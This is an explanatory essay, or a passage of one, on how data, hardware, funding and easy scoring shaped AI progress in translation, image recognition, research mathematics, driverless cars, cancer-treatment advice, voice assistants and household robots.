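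Canada's parliamentary debates are unusually good evidence that available data can steer research. Canada translated them because it has two official languages, not because anyone thought French would be easy for a computer. American agencies had wanted Russian translated, but statistical machine translation started with French, largely because the translated text was available.

Once researchers had a method for building translation systems that learned from text, funders could still choose which languages to focus on. *AI and the Everything in the Whole Wide World Benchmark* (2021) credits DARPA's sponsorship and IBM's data with spreading the common task method in both translation and speech. In the 2000s the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) ran regular tests of translation into English, with an emphasis on Arabic and Chinese, which US intelligence agencies wanted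 to read. DARPA paid for translated text in these languages, and systems that learned from it improved quickly. Forty years earlier, the government had funded work on Russian translation and got very little progress. The later effort probably did better mainly because researchers had faster computers and a method that could use more text to produce better translations.

### ImageNet and the graphics chip

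ImageNet is a collection of labelled photographs that Fei-Fei Li and her colleagues introduced in 2009. They took the pictures from the web and paid online workers to check what was in them. From 2010 to 2017, teams competed to classify objects using about a million of these pictures in 1,000 categories. The usual measure counted a program as wrong if the correct label wasn't among its five best guesses.

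The winner's error rate was about 28 per cent in 2010 and 26 per cent in 2011. In 2012 a team from the University of Toronto won with a deep neural network, a program with many layers of adjustable connections, and the error rate dropped to about 15 per cent. By 2015 it was below 4 per cent, and by 2017 about 2 per cent.

The data alone can't explain the drop in 2012, since teams had used the same kind of data for two years with little improvement. The method wasn't new either. Hooker points out in *The Hardware Lottery* (2020) that researchers had most of the necessary algorithms by 1989. She thinks the long delay was largely due to hardware. Neural networks need huge numbers of simple multiplications, which ordinary processors were bad at. Graphics processing units (GPUs), which companies had developed for video games and animation, could do many of them at once. In 2012 Google researchers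 used 16,000 processor cores to train a network that recognised cats. A year later, another team did the same task with two processor cores and four GPUs.

Video games were a large commercial market, and the people who bought them paid for much of what made image recognition trainable, though they weren't buying image recognition. The web had a similar effect, because people had uploaded millions of photographs for their own reasons. Li's team still had to find the money to label them, a deliberate investment in a problem that programs were then bad at.

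### Whether hardware picks the winners

Hooker uses the term "hardware lottery" for cases in which an idea wins because it suits the available hardware and software, not because it is better than the alternatives. This is hard to change because a new chip typically costs $30–80 million and takes two or three years to develop, so companies design chips for methods that already have customers. Her example is capsule networks, an alternative design for image recognition, which run reasonably well on ordinary processors but very badly on GPUs.

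Hooker argues from historical examples, and she acknowledges that it is hard to know whether an idea would have succeeded on different hardware. Her argument is most convincing for neural networks, because the same methods succeeded once the hardware changed. There is no such evidence for capsule networks, which may simply be a worse idea. Researchers can also influence what companies build. *First Tragedy, then Parse* (2023) recommends writing algorithms for hardware that isn't widely available yet, partly because this gives manufacturers a market.

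### Counting datasets and topics

Most researchers don't build their own datasets, so a popular one can influence thousands of projects. In *Reduced, Reused and Recycled*, Koch, Denton and colleagues (2021) measured how much researchers concentrated on a few datasets between 2015 and 2020. They compared 26,691 papers in 133 research areas, using records from Papers With Code, a website that links papers to datasets.

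They measured concentration with the Gini coefficient, which is 0 if papers use every dataset equally often and 1 if they all use the same one. In 2020 the median area had a coefficient of 0.60. An area with four datasets would have that coefficient if one dataset accounted for 70 per cent of uses and the others for 10 per cent each. After allowing for the size and age of each area, they estimated that the coefficient had risen by about 0.11 since 2015, though concentration grew more slowly in language research. Across all areas, twelve institutions had introduced the datasets behind more than half of 43,140 uses.

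Researchers also often borrowed datasets from other fields. Only about 7.5 per cent of papers on image generation tested their systems on datasets made for that task. Koch and colleagues worry that borrowed datasets may fit a problem badly, but image generation has since improved greatly, so a field evidently doesn't need many datasets of its own to advance.

The study is good evidence that researchers concentrate on the same datasets. It is weaker evidence that those datasets determined which capabilities improved, because Koch and colleagues counted how often datasets were used and didn't measure progress. They suspect that elite institutions shape the field's priorities through benchmarks, but say that their study didn't test this.

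Koch later made a stronger argument with Peterson. *Can We Trust AI Benchmarks?* (2025) summarises it. Koch and Peterson note that several rivals to deep learning faded rapidly after about 2014, and partly blame benchmarks that rewarded accuracy above everything else. Researchers could reliably make deep learning more accurate by using larger models and more data. But accuracy is also a large part of what users want, so the rivals may have faded mostly because they didn't work as well.

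Klinger, Mateos-Garcia and Stathoulopoulos (2020), in *A narrowing of AI research?*, studied topics instead of datasets. They used software to find the AI papers among 1.84 million papers on arXiv, a website where researchers share work before journals publish it, and to sort them into topics. They then measured diversity in three ways, based on how evenly the papers were spread across topics and how different the topics were. On two of the measures, diversity grew strongly after 2012 and levelled off from 2017. This growth in the early years of the deep learning boom counts against the idea that money and attention immediately narrowed the field.

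Research involving companies was less varied than other research. Companies concentrated on language, computer vision, recommendation systems and advertising, while academics did relatively more on medicine and ethics. Commercial demand would produce this pattern, but so would the availability of data, since internet companies had far more data on clicks than on medical scans.

The evidence that companies are narrower is also weaker when Klinger and colleagues compare individual organisations. They studied 188 organisations between 2018 and 2020, adjusting for how many papers each had published. Companies scored lower in all twelve versions of the analysis that used the same two measures, but the difference was more than twice its standard error in only three. Some famous universities, including MIT and Stanford, were among the narrowest organisations.

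Companies may have more influence through their computing power than through the number of papers they publish. They accounted for only about 10 per cent of participation in AI research, although this was ten times their share in other fields on arXiv. Klinger and colleagues cite a 2020 analysis by Ahmed and Wahed, which suggested that companies' involvement had created a "compute divide" between companies and the elite universities they worked with on one side and smaller institutions on the other.

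### Money and hardware that weren't enough

Funders and researchers tend to choose problems that look solvable, which makes their choices look more effective than they are. Schlangen (2020) notes in *Targeting the Benchmark* that researchers design benchmark tasks to be challenging but manageable with current methods. Progress on popular datasets could therefore be fast even if the datasets contributed nothing. This objection is somewhat persuasive for speech recognition, where Wayne chose work that he could evaluate, but much less so for the Canadian debates, which nobody produced for research.

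Failures are also less memorable than successes. In the 1980s, governments and companies invested heavily in expert systems, which apply rules that programmers have collected from specialists. A rule for repairing cars might be to check the spark plugs if the engine turns over but won't start and there is fuel in the tank. Some of these systems were useful for narrow jobs, but people had to write and maintain every rule, and the systems worked poorly in situations the rules didn't cover. The boom ended in the late 1980s, and funding for AI fell again.

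Japan's government launched the Fifth Generation project in 1982 as a ten-year plan to build computers that would reason using logic. The project produced working machines, but they didn't lead to the promised intelligent computers, and cheaper general-purpose computers kept getting faster.

These cases fit poorly with both Hooker's argument and the view that demand drives progress. She points out that rule-based AI suited the programming languages of the time, and that the Fifth Generation project designed its hardware for logic programming. The approach stalled even though it had money, eager customers and suitable tools. A field may stall only because it lacks something it needs, as neural networks did for decades, but funding more of the same work wouldn't necessarily provide it.

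### What carries over to language models

Before large language models, researchers usually built a separate system for each task. A grant for speech recognition might produce methods that others could use, but the resulting program couldn't translate text or recognise objects in photos. A single language model can now draft contracts and fix bugs, so training it for one kind of work may improve another. A field's progress therefore probably depends less on its own funding today than the older cases suggest.

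Hardware is unlikely to explain why coding is ahead of other capabilities, because labs use the same chips to train a model on code and on legal text. But it could help explain why nearly all leading language models are transformers, a design that suits GPUs. *Beyond Moore's Law* (2025) warns that chips optimised for transformers could lead researchers to neglect text diffusion, in which a model refines a whole passage over several steps instead of writing it one token at a time.

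The closest parallel to Canada's bilingual parliamentary debates is the public code on which OpenAI trained Codex before Copilot had any users. Existing data gave coding a head start that had little to do with demand, as it had for translation between English and French.

Shared tests probably matter more now than they did in the 1980s. DARPA's scores showed researchers which program was better, but people then had to work out how to improve the programs. In reinforcement learning, the training software uses the score to change the model directly.

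## Why did AI mathematics advance quickly when few customers pay for it?

Mathematics may have been the field where AI improved fastest, even though few people pay for mathematical proofs and only about 3 per cent of ChatGPT messages ask for mathematical calculation. If AI improved quickly only where customers paid for it, mathematics should have been one of the slowest fields.

### From word problems to open problems

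In 2024, labs still reported their new models' scores on GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems. An OpenAI researcher quoted by Willison recalled that models then quickly mastered two harder sets of high-school problems. In July 2025, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each announced that a model had reached the gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, the leading competition for high-school students, by solving five of the six problems. According to a post in the Lean community's *Zulip Chat Archive* (2025), OpenAI's model worked without the internet, programming tools or proof-checking software. It had about as much time as the students, but it wasn't clear how much computing power it used.

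FrontierMath Tier 4, Epoch AI's set of research-level problems, is much harder. *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (QbitAI, September 2026) put the best score at about 5 per cent at the benchmark's launch in July 2025. The later scores come from Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4* and *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath*, Digital Applied's *FrontierMath v2* (2026) and OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*.

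| Model | Score on Tier 4 | Version of the test |
|---|---|---|
| Best model in July 2025 | About 5% | Original |
| GPT-5 Pro | 13% | Original |
| GPT-5.4 Pro | 38% | Original |
| Claude Fable 5 | 88% | Corrected, June 2026 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 98% | Corrected, June 2026 |

Epoch AI declared the tier saturated in September 2026, according to QbitAI. The rise from 5 to 98 per cent somewhat overstates the improvement, because an audit found errors in 42 per cent of all FrontierMath problems and correcting them raised every model's score.

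OpenAI paid for FrontierMath and had the solutions to 28 of the original 48 Tier 4 problems, so its models might have had an unfair advantage. GPT-5.4 Pro's results show no sign of this. The model solved 7 of the 28 problems OpenAI could see (25 per cent) and 11 of the 20 OpenAI couldn't see (55 per cent).

OpenAI also tested its models on unsolved problems. It expanded this work after its models reached the top of its existing tests, according to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model*. On 8 September 2026 it claimed to have solved the Navier–Stokes problem, one of seven Millennium Prize Problems, each with a $1 million reward. Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026) reports that an unreleased model had produced a proof that the equations for fluid flow can break down in finite time.

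On 6 October, OpenAI published 722 manuscripts, mostly the work of the same model, in 372 groups of related results. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that OpenAI claimed full solutions to 63 per cent of the 372 problems and solutions to special cases of another 27 per cent. The model had attempted about 4,000 problems, so the claimed full solutions cover about 6 per cent of its attempts.

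On 20 November, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with Claude. The hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers, was probably the most famous unsolved problem in mathematics.

### How much of it is right?

A day after publishing the manuscripts, OpenAI withdrew three because of a sign error. It also revised 14 others, according to Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI’s AI solving problems that stumped researchers*. About 42 per cent of the results came with a complete proof in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step. But Leech and colleagues noted that nobody had yet confirmed that the Lean versions stated the original problems correctly.

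Mathematicians have been slow to check the rest. Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026) reported that Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London looked at thirty manuscripts in his own field. Seven seemed relevant to him, and only one had a Lean proof. In late November, Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) reported that the share with Lean proofs was still about 42 per cent. Andrew Sutherland of MIT expected most of the results to be correct or fixable, but thought some proofs would contain errors, possibly serious ones.

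One of the best-known results, a special case of the Hodge conjecture, also remained unchecked. In 72news.ru's *FT* (2026), a Russian summary of a Financial Times report, a number theorist whose work the result simplified said he didn't know whether anyone understood the proof.

Later in October, OpenAI announced three more results, including a proof that Yang–Mills theory, which underlies much of particle physics, exists in the mathematical sense. OpenAI initially kept the 1,147-page proof private. After the Lean code became public, *The Yang-Mills Publicity Stunt*, a post on a Columbia University blog, argued that the proof established only a weak kind of existence, which the Millennium Prize rules specifically exclude.

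The manuscripts are good evidence that AI can do research-level mathematics, but 372 is not yet a reliable count of the problems it has solved.

### Who would pay for a proof?

The Riemann hypothesis has no immediate practical applications, according to IBTimes Australia's *Anthropic Mathematician Claims Claude Helped Prove Riemann Hypothesis*. The Clay Mathematics Institute will consider awarding its $1 million prize only once mathematicians generally accept the proof and at least two years have passed since its publication.

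The prizes are also small compared with what labs may spend to win them. According to Information Age's *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (2026), Alpöge and another mathematician, Tristan Buckmaster, alleged that OpenAI had used their data and ideas on the Navier–Stokes problem and then spent about $15 million on computing power to solve it. OpenAI denied the allegations. If the $15 million figure is roughly right, the prize would cover less than a tenth of the cost.

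Mathematicians aren't a large source of subscriptions either. OpenAI says in *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* that it has offered 100,000 scientists and mathematicians free access to its best ChatGPT models.

Several start-ups nevertheless specialise in mathematics. Quanta Magazine's *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived* (2026) names Harmonic, Axiom Math, Logical Intelligence and Math Inc. Axiom raised $200 million in March 2026, in a round led by Menlo Ventures. Its AI agents have since translated the Stacks Project, an open reference work of about 7,654 pages, into 16 million lines of Lean, according to UA.News' *AxiomMath announces verification of the Stacks Project*. Axiom hopes AI agents will build new work on these checked results.

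Harmonic's Aristotle system checks its answers in Lean, and the company hopes to sell reliable reasoning for software and other work in which mistakes are expensive. Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* explains that Microsoft originally developed Lean to check software. A bank, for instance, might pay for a proof that its payment program can never send the same transfer twice.

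Published sales figures for these companies are hard to find. The $200 million is evidence of what investors expect, and it came after models were already good at mathematics. So current demand can't explain the progress, although labs may also have expected to sell verified software one day.

### Why labs worked on mathematics anyway

Mathematics is a convenient test of reasoning because a problem may take only a few lines to state but many correct steps to solve. Labs can also choose the difficulty, from school arithmetic to questions that experts have failed to answer for decades. OpenAI says in *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* that evaluating its models on mathematics and other sciences will help it develop tools for those fields. In May 2026, OpenAI disproved Erdős's famous unit-distance conjecture while evaluating an unreleased model.

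Prestige is another likely motive, since Toner noted that success in mathematics impresses outsiders. The Information Age article suggests that research-level results could support the idea that OpenAI is close to artificial general intelligence, AI that surpasses people at nearly all mental work. That would help the company, which is planning to sell shares at a valuation of up to $1.4 trillion. *The Yang-Mills Publicity Stunt* makes the same accusation more bluntly. These are outsiders' guesses, but OpenAI's staff have been eager to announce mathematical breakthroughs. In October 2025, one of its managers wrote that GPT-5 had solved ten open Erdős problems, according to The Decoder's *Leading OpenAI researcher announced a GPT-5 math breakthrough that never happened*. GPT-5 had only found existing solutions missed by the mathematician who runs a website of these problems.

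Labs may also want to attract mathematicians. Quanta Magazine reports that some are leaving universities for OpenAI, Google and the start-ups. Interesting problems presumably help with recruitment, but mathematicians may also be joining because the models have become so good.

Jeremy Avigad, who directs an institute for computer-aided mathematics at Carnegie Mellon University, told Quanta that companies increasingly see mathematics as part of the route to general intelligence and want to combine its precision with the insights of machine learning. Axios' *AI is changing math* (2026) mentions the hope that better mathematics will speed up discoveries in medicine and engineering. A lab that shares these views could expect to earn money from training its models in mathematics, even if it sells no mathematics.

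Philanthropists have also contributed, though on a smaller scale. The trading firm XTX Markets launched the $10 million AIMO Prize in 2023 to encourage openly shared models that could win gold at the Olympiad. A year later, XTX and Renaissance Philanthropy started the AI for Math Fund with $9.2 million for tools, datasets and research. These sums are large for academic mathematicians but too small to explain the leading labs' progress.

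### How a computer marks mathematics

Suppose a model has to find how many whole numbers from 1 to 1,000 are divisible by 3 or 5. There are 333 multiples of 3 and 200 multiples of 5, but 66 numbers are multiples of both and must be subtracted once, so the answer is 333 + 200 − 66 = 467. A program compares the model's final number with the stored answer. An attempt that omits this subtraction gives 533 and scores 0.

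This check takes almost no compute, but it doesn't cover the reasoning, so a model that makes two errors that cancel out still scores 1. It also doesn't work for questions that ask for a proof.

Lean can check the proof itself. Suppose the model must prove that the sum of two even numbers is even. An even number is twice a whole number, so the model starts with a = 2m and b = 2n and has to find a whole number k for which a + b = 2k. It proposes k = m + n. Lean confirms that 2m + 2n equals 2(m + n) and accepts the proof. It would have rejected k = m + n + 1.

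A small part of Lean called the kernel checks that each step follows from basic axioms. Training software can therefore give the model a score of 1 for an accepted proof and 0 for a rejected one, even if no person could have found the proof. Google DeepMind trained AlphaProof this way on millions of problems, and in 2024 AlphaProof helped the company reach the Olympiad's silver-medal standard.

But Lean can't check whether a person wrote down the right theorem. Suppose someone accidentally adds the assumption that a is odd as well as even. No such number exists, so Lean will accept a proof of any conclusion, including that a + b is odd.

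People therefore had to do more than run Alpöge's 17 million lines of code to confirm the Riemann result. The Lean community blog's *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) describes four checks:

- Experts had already vetted the statement of the hypothesis in Mathlib, Lean's shared library of mathematics.
- Dozens of people compiled the code without errors.
- Two independent tools confirmed that the theorem Alpöge had proved was exactly the one in Mathlib.
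- Several proof checkers, written in different programming languages, accepted the proof.

The community declared "full confidence" in the proof a day after its release.

Anders Hansen of the University of Cambridge and his colleagues found that the Lean code for OpenAI's Navier–Stokes proof doesn't match the argument in the company's paper, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up*. Hansen thinks the code does solve the problem, and OpenAI says its models may have found two different proofs.

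Easy checking can't explain all the progress, because much of it came without the proof checker Lean. OpenAI's Olympiad model wrote its proofs in ordinary language. In *Our First Proof submissions* (2026), OpenAI says that research-level proofs are hard to check without experts. Labs may have built good automatic graders for such proofs, or skills learned on easy-to-grade problems may have carried over to them.

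Models also seem to have learned to write correct proofs before they learned to write readable ones. Roland Bauerschmidt of New York University called some of OpenAI's manuscripts "AI slop", and a colleague of the Information Age writer found one unintelligible. Lean checks whether a proof is valid but not whether anyone can follow it. The poor writing is therefore some evidence that trainability explains the fast progress, as is Karpathy's complaint about code that works but is clumsy. OpenAI has promised better explanations in future releases. If the explanations improve quickly, the main problem was probably lack of effort.

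### Demand wasn't necessary, but priorities may have been

AI advanced quickly in mathematics even though few people pay for it, but that progress may have depended on labs choosing to work on it. According to Barber and Denain, OpenAI trained its o1 model on mathematics and coding problems with answers that a computer could check. OpenAI also paid for FrontierMath and used its most capable model on thousands of open problems. Another company might have used the same computing power for work that more customers pay for, such as preparing tax returns.

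A better test of whether priorities matter would be a field that is as easy to score as mathematics but that labs neglect. Toner's poems with strict formal rules might be one. If models have improved at those poems as fast as at mathematics, trainability alone might explain the progress, although spillover could too. If they have improved much more slowly, the labs' choice to focus on mathematics probably mattered.

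It is also unclear whether mathematics needed less effort than code for the same progress. Its training tasks are probably cheaper. Suppose a mathematics problem costs $20, a coding task costs $1,000, and training on either takes $2,400 of computing power, as Mechanize estimated. Mathematics would then cost $2,420 in total and code $3,400, a difference of only about 29 per cent. If the model takes longer to solve mathematics problems, training on them could easily cost more than training on code.

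OpenAI's October release gives some idea of what it costs to use a trained model. The average result took the equivalent of about three hours of ChatGPT Pro, which Leech and colleagues very roughly value at $100 to $1,000. If each of the 4,000 attempts cost that much, the total would be $400,000 to $4 million, or about $1,100 to $10,800 for each of the 372 groups of results. These estimates leave out the cost of training the model, the cost that matters for comparing trainability.

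Sutherland wants OpenAI to publish the problems its model failed to solve, which would make progress easier to measure. Even then, there is no obvious way to compare proving new theorems with writing working programs. The claim that mathematics needed less effort than code is plausible, but nobody outside the labs can check it.

### Does mathematical training improve other work?

If training on mathematics makes models better at coding, customers who pay for coding tools may have indirectly paid for the progress in mathematics. That progress would still show that a capability can advance quickly without its own customers, but it would be much weaker evidence that labs can make rapid progress without commercial demand.

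The direct evidence is limited. The founder who told Barber and Denain that mathematics tasks do less to improve other capabilities was talking about the tasks on sale in early 2026. The first mathematics problems could still have taught models the general habits Toner mentioned, even if another thousand problems would add little.

OpenAI reports leading results for GPT-6 Astra in software engineering and computer use as well as mathematics, which is strong evidence that one model can excel at both mathematics and professional work. These results are weak evidence that training in one area improves performance in the others, because OpenAI presumably trained the model on all of them.

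The Riemann result doesn't settle the question either. Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* suggests that such ability may not extend far beyond abstract fields like mathematics and coding, so a model could solve the hardest problems and still struggle to plan a wedding. It also suggests that this mathematical skill could help researchers improve AI models. Labs would then have a reason to keep investing in mathematics even if the skill never carried over to everyday tasks.

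## Where has heavy investment bought little progress?

Companies expected huge markets for AI in driverless cars, cancer treatment, voice assistants and household robots. They spent heavily but made little progress for years, whereas mathematics advanced quickly with few customers. If investment were all that mattered, these four areas should be among AI's strongest.

Most of this work is much harder than coding to attempt repeatedly and score cheaply, though not always for the same reason.

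| Work | What one attempt takes | How soon the result is clear | What a mistake costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixing a bug | A run on a computer | Within minutes | Another run |
| Driving across a city | A car and an hour on the road | The same day, but crashes are rare | Possibly a life |
| Choosing a cancer treatment | A patient | Months or years later | Possibly a life |
| Answering a spoken request | A few seconds of a customer's time | At once for a timer, perhaps never for advice | Usually little |
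| Tidying a room | A robot and several minutes | At once | A broken plate, or an injury |

### Driverless cars

In 2009 Google started the driverless-car project that became its sister company Waymo. In 2016 Ford promised a car without a steering wheel for ride services by 2021, but it had no such car on the road when it stopped funding its partner Argo AI in 2022. General Motors spent more than $10 billion on its robotaxi company, Cruise, before giving up in December 2024, fourteen months after a Cruise car in San Francisco dragged a pedestrian whom another car had hit.

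Waymo kept going and raised $5.6 billion in a single round in 2024. Its paid rides grew from about 50,000 a week in May 2024 to more than 500,000 a week in 2026, according to UA.News' *Waymo opens robotaxi access to teens in six US cities*. *Waymo’s California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up* (Hubbard, 2026) reports 1.53 million rides in California alone in September.

The cars also seem to be safer than human drivers. El Español's *Waymo suma 50 millones de millas autónomas cada trimestre* (2026) reports that they had driven 271.3 million miles with nobody at the wheel by the end of June 2026. They had 0.67 injury crashes per million miles, compared with 3.77 for people driving in the same areas. These are Waymo's own figures, though it used police data for the comparison.

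Crashes are rare, which helps explain why this took so long. Human drivers average one injury crash every 265,000 miles, so a test car could drive for years without showing whether it was any safer. Deaths are far rarer, at roughly one for every 80 million miles driven in the United States. Even if a company's cars had killed nobody, they would need to drive about 240 million miles before it could be 95 per cent confident that they were no more dangerous than human drivers, because cars exactly as dangerous would get that far without a death about 5 per cent of the time. Waymo's fleet reached that combined distance only in 2026. Engineers can test their cars in simulators, but simulated pedestrians may not behave like real ones.

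Regulation has also slowed driverless cars, sometimes in response to how they drive. In November 2026 California barred Waymo from its freeways, according to Сега's *Waymo спря безпилотните таксита след инциденти* (2026), after three cars entered a construction zone and, the next day, another tried to get around police cars that were holding back traffic. Waymo suspended paid freeway rides in every market, though it still carries passengers on city streets. Because the ban was a response to these incidents, it is evidence of weak capability. Hubbard also found that Waymo's cars drive nearly half their California miles without a passenger, but that is mainly a problem for its taxi business.

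### Watson for Oncology

IBM's Watson computer beat the best human players of the quiz show *Jeopardy!* in 2011. The next day, IBM advertised that it was exploring uses in health care, finance, law and academia (Lohr, 2021, *What Ever Happened to IBM's Watson*).

One of the first projects was a system to advise cancer doctors at MD Anderson Cancer Center in Houston. IBM and the hospital announced it in October 2013, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *MD Anderson may sever IBM Watson partnership*. The hospital spent $62.1 million on the project and then abandoned it. The Cancer Letter's *Audit* (2017) reports that auditors also found the hospital had skirted procurement rules, so bad management may explain part of the failure.

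IBM developed Watson for Oncology with Memorial Sloan Kettering Cancer Center. IBM's Watson health division employed 7,000 people and expected a $200 billion market. Yet *IBM Pitched Its Watson Supercomputer as a Revolution in Cancer Care*, an investigation by the medical news site STAT published in Scientific American, found that only a few dozen hospitals had adopted the product after three years on sale. Doctors and engineers had needed nearly six years to train it on seven types of cancer.

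A couple of dozen doctors trained Watson by telling it which treatments they preferred, even where the evidence was thin. The training didn't use patient outcomes. At one session, three specialists tried to agree on what Watson should recommend when bladder cancer persisted after six rounds of chemotherapy, and one pointed out that many such questions had no trial to settle them.

Learning from outcomes would have been far harder. A doctor can't restart a patient's illness to try a different drug, and may never find out how well the first one worked. In MIT Technology Review's *A Reality Check for IBM’s AI Ambitions*, Paul Tang, a doctor who worked for Watson Health, recalls that when he asked how soon his wife could expect to return to her normal routines after a knee replacement, her surgeon didn't know.

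Patient records were also scarce for this purpose. Lynda Chin, who led the MD Anderson project, told STAT that even 10,000 lung cancer patients was not a very big number. Sorting them by four stages of disease, ten genetic types and five treatments would give 200 groups averaging 50 patients each, too few to detect most differences in survival. The records were full of acronyms, shorthand and mistakes. *How IBM Watson Overpromised and Underdelivered on AI Health Care* (Strickland, 2019) reports that Watson had difficulty interpreting medical text in many of its attempted uses.

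*Leveraging artificial intelligence to support surgical oncology multidisciplinary team decision-making* (Wu, Aseem and colleagues, 2026) provides the best evidence on what Watson achieved. The review includes 26 studies of Watson, most of which compared its recommendations with those of hospital doctors. The review's text reports agreement ranging from 23.2 to 95.8 per cent, but its results also include a study in which Watson's recommendations matched the doctors' for only 11.9 per cent of 42 stomach cancer patients.

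Some disagreements weren't caused by flaws in Watson. In a Chinese study of 1,977 breast cancer patients, Watson's recommendations differed from the doctors' in 44 per cent of cases. The doctors attributed 11 per cent of these disagreements to treatments that weren't available in China. Another 33 per cent arose because Watson departed from the American guidelines on which IBM had largely based it, and 8 per cent because Watson didn't include the treatment the doctors chose. The remaining 48 per cent were differences in clinical judgement, and agreement rates can't show which choice was right.

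Watson's advice also went out of date, because its makers had to update it by hand. When South Korea began paying for newer drugs for bowel cancer that had spread, Watson kept recommending older chemotherapy, so its agreement with doctors fell from 64.2 to 20.3 per cent.

Wu and colleagues also reviewed eight studies of decision trees, flowcharts based on published guidelines. In seven, agreement with doctors or guidelines was between 81 and 99 per cent. The studies covered different patients, and a program that follows guidelines will naturally agree with doctors who do the same. Still, such high agreement from simple flowcharts makes it hard to believe that IBM's investment bought much ability to choose treatments.

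Peter Greulich, a former IBM brand manager, thought IBM had invested too little. He calculated that matching its 1960s effort on mainframe computers, relative to earnings, would have cost $137 billion. More money might have bought more records, and IBM did pay $2.6 billion for a company with data on 100 million patients. But five-year survival rates take five years to measure, regardless of spending. IBM sold much of the Watson Health business to an investment firm in 2022.

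### Alexa

Amazon released its voice assistant, Alexa, in 2014. It planned to sell Echo speakers cheaply and earn the money back when people used them to shop or signed up for other services. According to Mobile World Live, customers mostly used free functions such as alarms and weather reports instead. A former senior employee told the Wall Street Journal, "We worried we’ve hired 10,000 people and we’ve built a smart timer."

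Amazon's devices division lost more than $25 billion between 2017 and 2021, according to internal documents that the Wall Street Journal obtained and GeekWire summarised. Thurrott's *Amazon Reportedly Lost Over $25 Billion on its Devices Business* notes that the division also sells Kindles, Fire TV sticks and video doorbells, so the figure doesn't cover Alexa alone. It also doesn't measure research spending, since part of the loss came from selling speakers too cheaply.

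Amazon had microphones in millions of homes, customers repeated their requests all day, and a wrong answer rarely hurt anyone, so poor training conditions are a weak explanation for Alexa's limited progress. The early Alexa was bad at open-ended conversation but set timers well. Amazon's problem was that customers don't pay to set timers. Even an assistant that understood every word might have sold few groceries, because most people like to see what they are buying.

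Alexa+, a new version of Alexa, can handle longer requests and costs $20 a month or comes with a Prime membership. Yet Alexa has consistently lost money since its release, according to The Indian Express' *Amazon shuffles Alexa leadership following high-end tablet release* (October 2026). More than 400 million customers used Alexa for Shopping in twelve months, according to Modern Retail's *Amazon says more than 400M customers have used Alexa for Shopping* (2026). But that assistant, called Rufus until May, is part of Amazon's app and website, so its popularity doesn't show that people have started shopping by voice.

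### Robots in the home

The start-up Figure announced more than $1 billion of new investment in September 2025 to develop humanoid robots. A month later its competitor 1X began taking orders for NEO, a $20,000 robot that it said would fold laundry and tidy shelves by itself.

In an early test by journalists, 1X's NEO robot took more than a minute to fetch a bottle of water and two minutes to fold one piece of clothing, and it nearly fell while closing a dishwasher. A person wearing a virtual-reality headset controlled all of these movements, according to SMARTmania's *Žehlení, zalévání i úklid*. 1X presents this human control as a feature. Buyers will get a robot that can do only basic tasks alone, and an employee can guide it through the rest, which also produces training data. The company wants data from real homes because they differ in what they contain and where things are kept.

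Market Business News' *Physical AI takes robots into factory pilots and home trials* reports a better result from Figure. In September 2026 the company said its robots had completed 56 per cent of trials in 30 unfamiliar homes, on tasks such as making beds and folding towels. That is impressive for research but poor for a product. If each chore succeeds independently at that rate, a robot will finish four in a row in about one in ten attempts.

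Price is becoming less of an obstacle. The average price of humanoids made by the Chinese company Unitree fell 72 per cent between 2023 and 2025, according to Hindustan Times' *Humanoid robots are coming*. The same article explains that doing a task once is much easier than doing it hundreds of times a day for years. A robot that handles 200 dishes a day and drops 1 per cent of them will drop two a day, which no owner will tolerate for long. So household robots, unlike Alexa, are held back mainly by their limited abilities.

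### Failures or delays?

The strongest counterargument is that these investments are taking longer than expected rather than failing. Driverless cars would have topped this list in 2022, but Waymo now completes about 51,000 rides a day in California. By 2030, household robots could seem an equally poor example of failure.

This is right about driverless cars, but a delay is still evidence about how easily a skill can be trained. Ford missed the date it set, which suggests it misjudged how quickly spending would improve the cars' driving. A missed date is weaker evidence if the company chose it to impress investors, as some probably did.

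It also matters whether sustained spending solved the problem or a method developed elsewhere did. Spending probably explains much of Waymo's success. The company had access to the same advances in neural networks as Cruise and Argo AI, so those advances alone can't explain why it succeeded. For about seventeen years it collected driving data, mapped streets and improved its cars. Cruise might have succeeded too if General Motors had kept funding it.

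Alexa is closer to the opposite case. After a decade of recordings and enormous losses, Amazon built Alexa+ partly on Anthropic's Claude, a general language model not developed for smart speakers. TechNews' *亞馬遜重整 Alexa+ 架構，逐漸用自家模型取代 Anthropic Claude 以壓低 AI 支出* (2026) describes internal documents showing that Amazon has been moving requests to its own models to save money. Amazon's investment in voice assistants evidently didn't produce the general language model that Alexa lacked, though it did give Alexa+ its initial speakers and customers.

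Watson had a similar problem with reading medical records. General language models have since become much better at understanding text, but they came too late for Watson for Oncology.

Robotics has benefited from both investment in data and technology developed for other purposes. Figure trained two versions of its model on the same task-specific data under otherwise identical conditions, but first trained one of them on the company's dataset of human behaviour. That version completed 56 per cent of trials, and the other completed 9 per cent. Figure ran the test itself, but this is the most direct evidence from any of the four fields that buying or collecting data can produce a large improvement where training is difficult. Consumer drones created a market for small, strong motors that also suit robot arms, and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, which wasn't designed for robots, has taught itself to paint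 a picture with a robot arm.

### Was progress proportional to the money?

Testing whether progress is proportional to investment across driving and coding requires a measure of progress that suits both fields. Sales are the easiest measure to find, but they are a poor measure of ability.

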